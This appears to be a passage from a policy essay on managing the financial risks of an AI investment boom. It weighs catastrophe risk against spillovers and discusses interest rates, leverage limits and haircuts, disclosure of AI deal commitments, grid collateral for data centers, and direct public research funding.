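Even a small added risk of catastrophe can outweigh ordinary benefits. If the large boom made a disaster costing $120 trillion, about a year of world output, one percentage point more likely, the expected loss would cancel the boom's $1.2 trillion of spillovers. If the disaster could kill most people, the acceptable increase in risk would be far smaller.

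Nobody can measure that percentage point, and some of the boom's effects are beneficial. Defenders use the same models to find and repair weaknesses, safety researchers need capable systems to study, and useful medicines may arrive sooner. If one country's investors hold back, a less careful developer elsewhere may take the lead. The harm to safety depends mainly on what people would do with more time. If the boom brings a dangerous system forward by two years, governments and researchers lose whatever preparation they would have done in those two years.

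A crash would not necessarily provide that time. In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht is confident that the core investments in frontier AI would survive a crash, but worries about its effect on AI policy. Many experts earned their credibility by predicting fast progress, so politicians who thought a bubble had burst might stop listening to them while the most capable systems kept improving.

### Raising interest rates or cleaning up afterward

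A central bank that suspects a bubble can raise interest rates to restrain it, or wait for the crash and cut them. Raising rates is a poor way to protect experiments. If the discount rate rises from 5% to 8%, $100 million due next year loses 3% of its present value, while $100 million due in ten years loses 25%. Higher rates therefore hurt long research projects most, and do little to deter an investor who expects AI shares to rise 30% this year.

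Odlyzko (2024) argues that Britain's investment mania of the 1860s shows high interest rates may not be enough to deflate a bubble. Lars Svensson, a former deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, calculated in 2017 that the costs of raising rates to prevent a crisis clearly exceed the benefits, chiefly because unemployment would already be higher if a crisis came anyway. But such calculations depend on how much a rate increase lowers the chance of a crisis, which is hard to estimate.

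A central bank that responds only after a bubble bursts spares the experiments the bubble funds, and rate cuts helped keep the 2001 recession mild. But investors have learned to expect such cuts. Irwin lists 2001, 2007, 2016 and 2019 as years when market turbulence led the Fed to change course. Expecting this help can encourage people to borrow more during the next boom, since they keep the gains and the central bank limits the losses.

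Rescuing the economy after a crash can also start another bubble. The Daily Star's *There’s no such thing as a ‘good’ bubble* describes how the Fed cut rates after the dot-com crash while the government's budget provided a stimulus worth 5.5% of GDP. The low rates then fed the housing boom. If that rescue caused even a fifth of the damage after 2008, the internet boom's net benefit was much smaller than it appears.

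In 2026 the Fed has little control over the choice. Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports that some policymakers suggested a half-point rate increase for December, even though the Fed had also flagged the risks from AI. Irwin quotes the economist Tim Duy, who thinks markets would have to fall much further to prevent more increases in January and March. Because a quick rescue may not come, reducing exposure by other means is more important.

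### Limiting leverage

In *Productive Bubbles*, Janeway argues that regulators should track leverage and let bubbles with little debt run their course. It is rarely obvious at first which technologies will prove useful, and investors punished for backing one bubble may not back the next.

Borrowed money can also create the bubble. In *Bubbles and Speculation*, Caballero teaches a model by Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale in which buyers overpay because lenders bear part of the loss. For example, an asset with a 25% chance of paying $200 and a 75% chance of paying nothing is worth $50. Ignoring interest, a buyer who borrows the full price of $100 and defaults if the asset fails has an expected gain of $25, while the lender has an expected loss of $75. If the buyer has to put up half the price, the buyer's expected loss is $12.50, so the buyer turns the purchase down.

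BIS recommends a rule of this kind for investors who borrow against securities. They would have to cover a minimum share of the price, called a haircut, with their own money. With a 5% haircut, a fund can hold securities worth 20 times its own money. With a 10% haircut, it can hold ten times. If a fund at its limit holds $100 million of shares and they fall by 1%, it has to sell $19 million of shares to get back to its limit under a 5% haircut, and $9 million under a 10% haircut. BIS also recommends stricter cash requirements for funds whose investors can withdraw at any time, and full implementation of Basel III, the international bank capital rules.

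These limits come closest to cutting exposure without cutting experiments, because young startups raise nearly all their money by selling shares. They would do more harm to a small cloud company that borrows to buy chips and rents them to startups. There is fairly good evidence that such limits slow ordinary lending. Cerutti, Claessens and Laeven (2017) studied 119 countries and found that credit grew more slowly where governments used them more. But the effect was weaker in countries with open, sophisticated financial systems, and borrowers sometimes turned to foreign lenders. The AI boom already relies heavily on private credit and special-purpose companies, so a rule that covered only banks would mostly move debt to places where it is harder to track.

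### Making commitments visible

Regulators need to know about debts before they can limit them. The BIS warns that AI companies disclose the terms of many deals so poorly that the same asset could serve as security for several loans. Supplier guarantees are even harder to count. In September 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy, through early 2032, any data center capacity that CoreWeave failed to sell.

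Disclosure would also help investors who think they are diversified. A pension fund that owns Microsoft shares, a data center fund, a private credit fund and an insurer's bonds may depend on the same few AI tenants through all four. Stefan Hepp, writing for Chicago Booth, wants investors to ask who ultimately supplies the cash and how easily that party can leave. A ten-year contract guarantees little income if the customer can cancel after 90 days.

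A useful rule would make companies publish, in one place, their purchase contracts, guarantees, exit rights, largest counterparties and leases that haven't begun. This would cost little and wouldn't stop any experiments. Companies would object that rivals could learn their prices, but they could report totals and dates without revealing the price of each chip. The more serious objection is that disclosure doesn't make anyone cautious. Meta disclosed its Hyperion guarantee, and investors still bought $27 billion of bonds. Bad news could also trigger a sell-off, although a sell-off in 2026 would do less damage than one after another two years of borrowing.

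### Charging data centers for the grid they need

If a utility spends $100 million on equipment for a data center that has a 30% chance of never opening, the expected cost of unused equipment is $30 million. The developer will ignore that cost if the utility's other customers would have to pay it. Requiring the developer to post $100 million as security makes it take the cost into account, and it may decide not to build.

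Such rules reduce exposure by protecting customers who never chose the risk and by discouraging speculative projects. The drop in connection requests after Ohio adopted its terms suggests that developers respond. The rules barely affect startups and university researchers, who rent computing power rather than build data centers.

Strict collateral requirements favor rich companies, however. Microsoft can easily guarantee a payment that a new cloud company can't, so customers may have fewer suppliers. Developers can also move to a state with weaker rules, which gives each state a reason to undercut its neighbors. A common national standard would help, and so would letting small developers pay for connections in stages as they build.

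### Paying for research directly

If the main benefit of a boom is knowledge that investors can't capture, governments can pay for that knowledge without paying for the boom. Janeway's example is the US Department of Defense after the Second World War, which funded the research behind computers and chips and then became their first customer, with contracts it could renew and enlarge if the products worked. He thinks this is better than guaranteeing loans to a few companies, as the government did for Solyndra, a solar company that went bankrupt. Staged contracts let the government stop funding a project, just as staged venture funding lets investors stop.

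Some evidence supports small grants for early experiments. Sabrina Howell (2017) compared companies that narrowly won or missed research grants from the US Department of Energy. An early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of raising venture capital later, while the larger grants that followed had little effect. Public money could also fund work that companies neglect when they race each other, such as AI safety, where a modest sum might do more for society than another large training run.

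Governments pick bad projects too, and politicians find it hard to end them. In a boom, new funding may mainly raise researchers' pay. Austan Goolsbee showed in 1998 that higher American research spending went largely into scientists' salaries, because the number of scientists changes slowly. The same grant buys more after a crash, when researchers are looking for work and chips are cheap. But tax revenue falls then, and many governments are already deep in debt. A government that wanted to fund research through a bust would have to set the money aside, or commit to the spending by law, during the boom.
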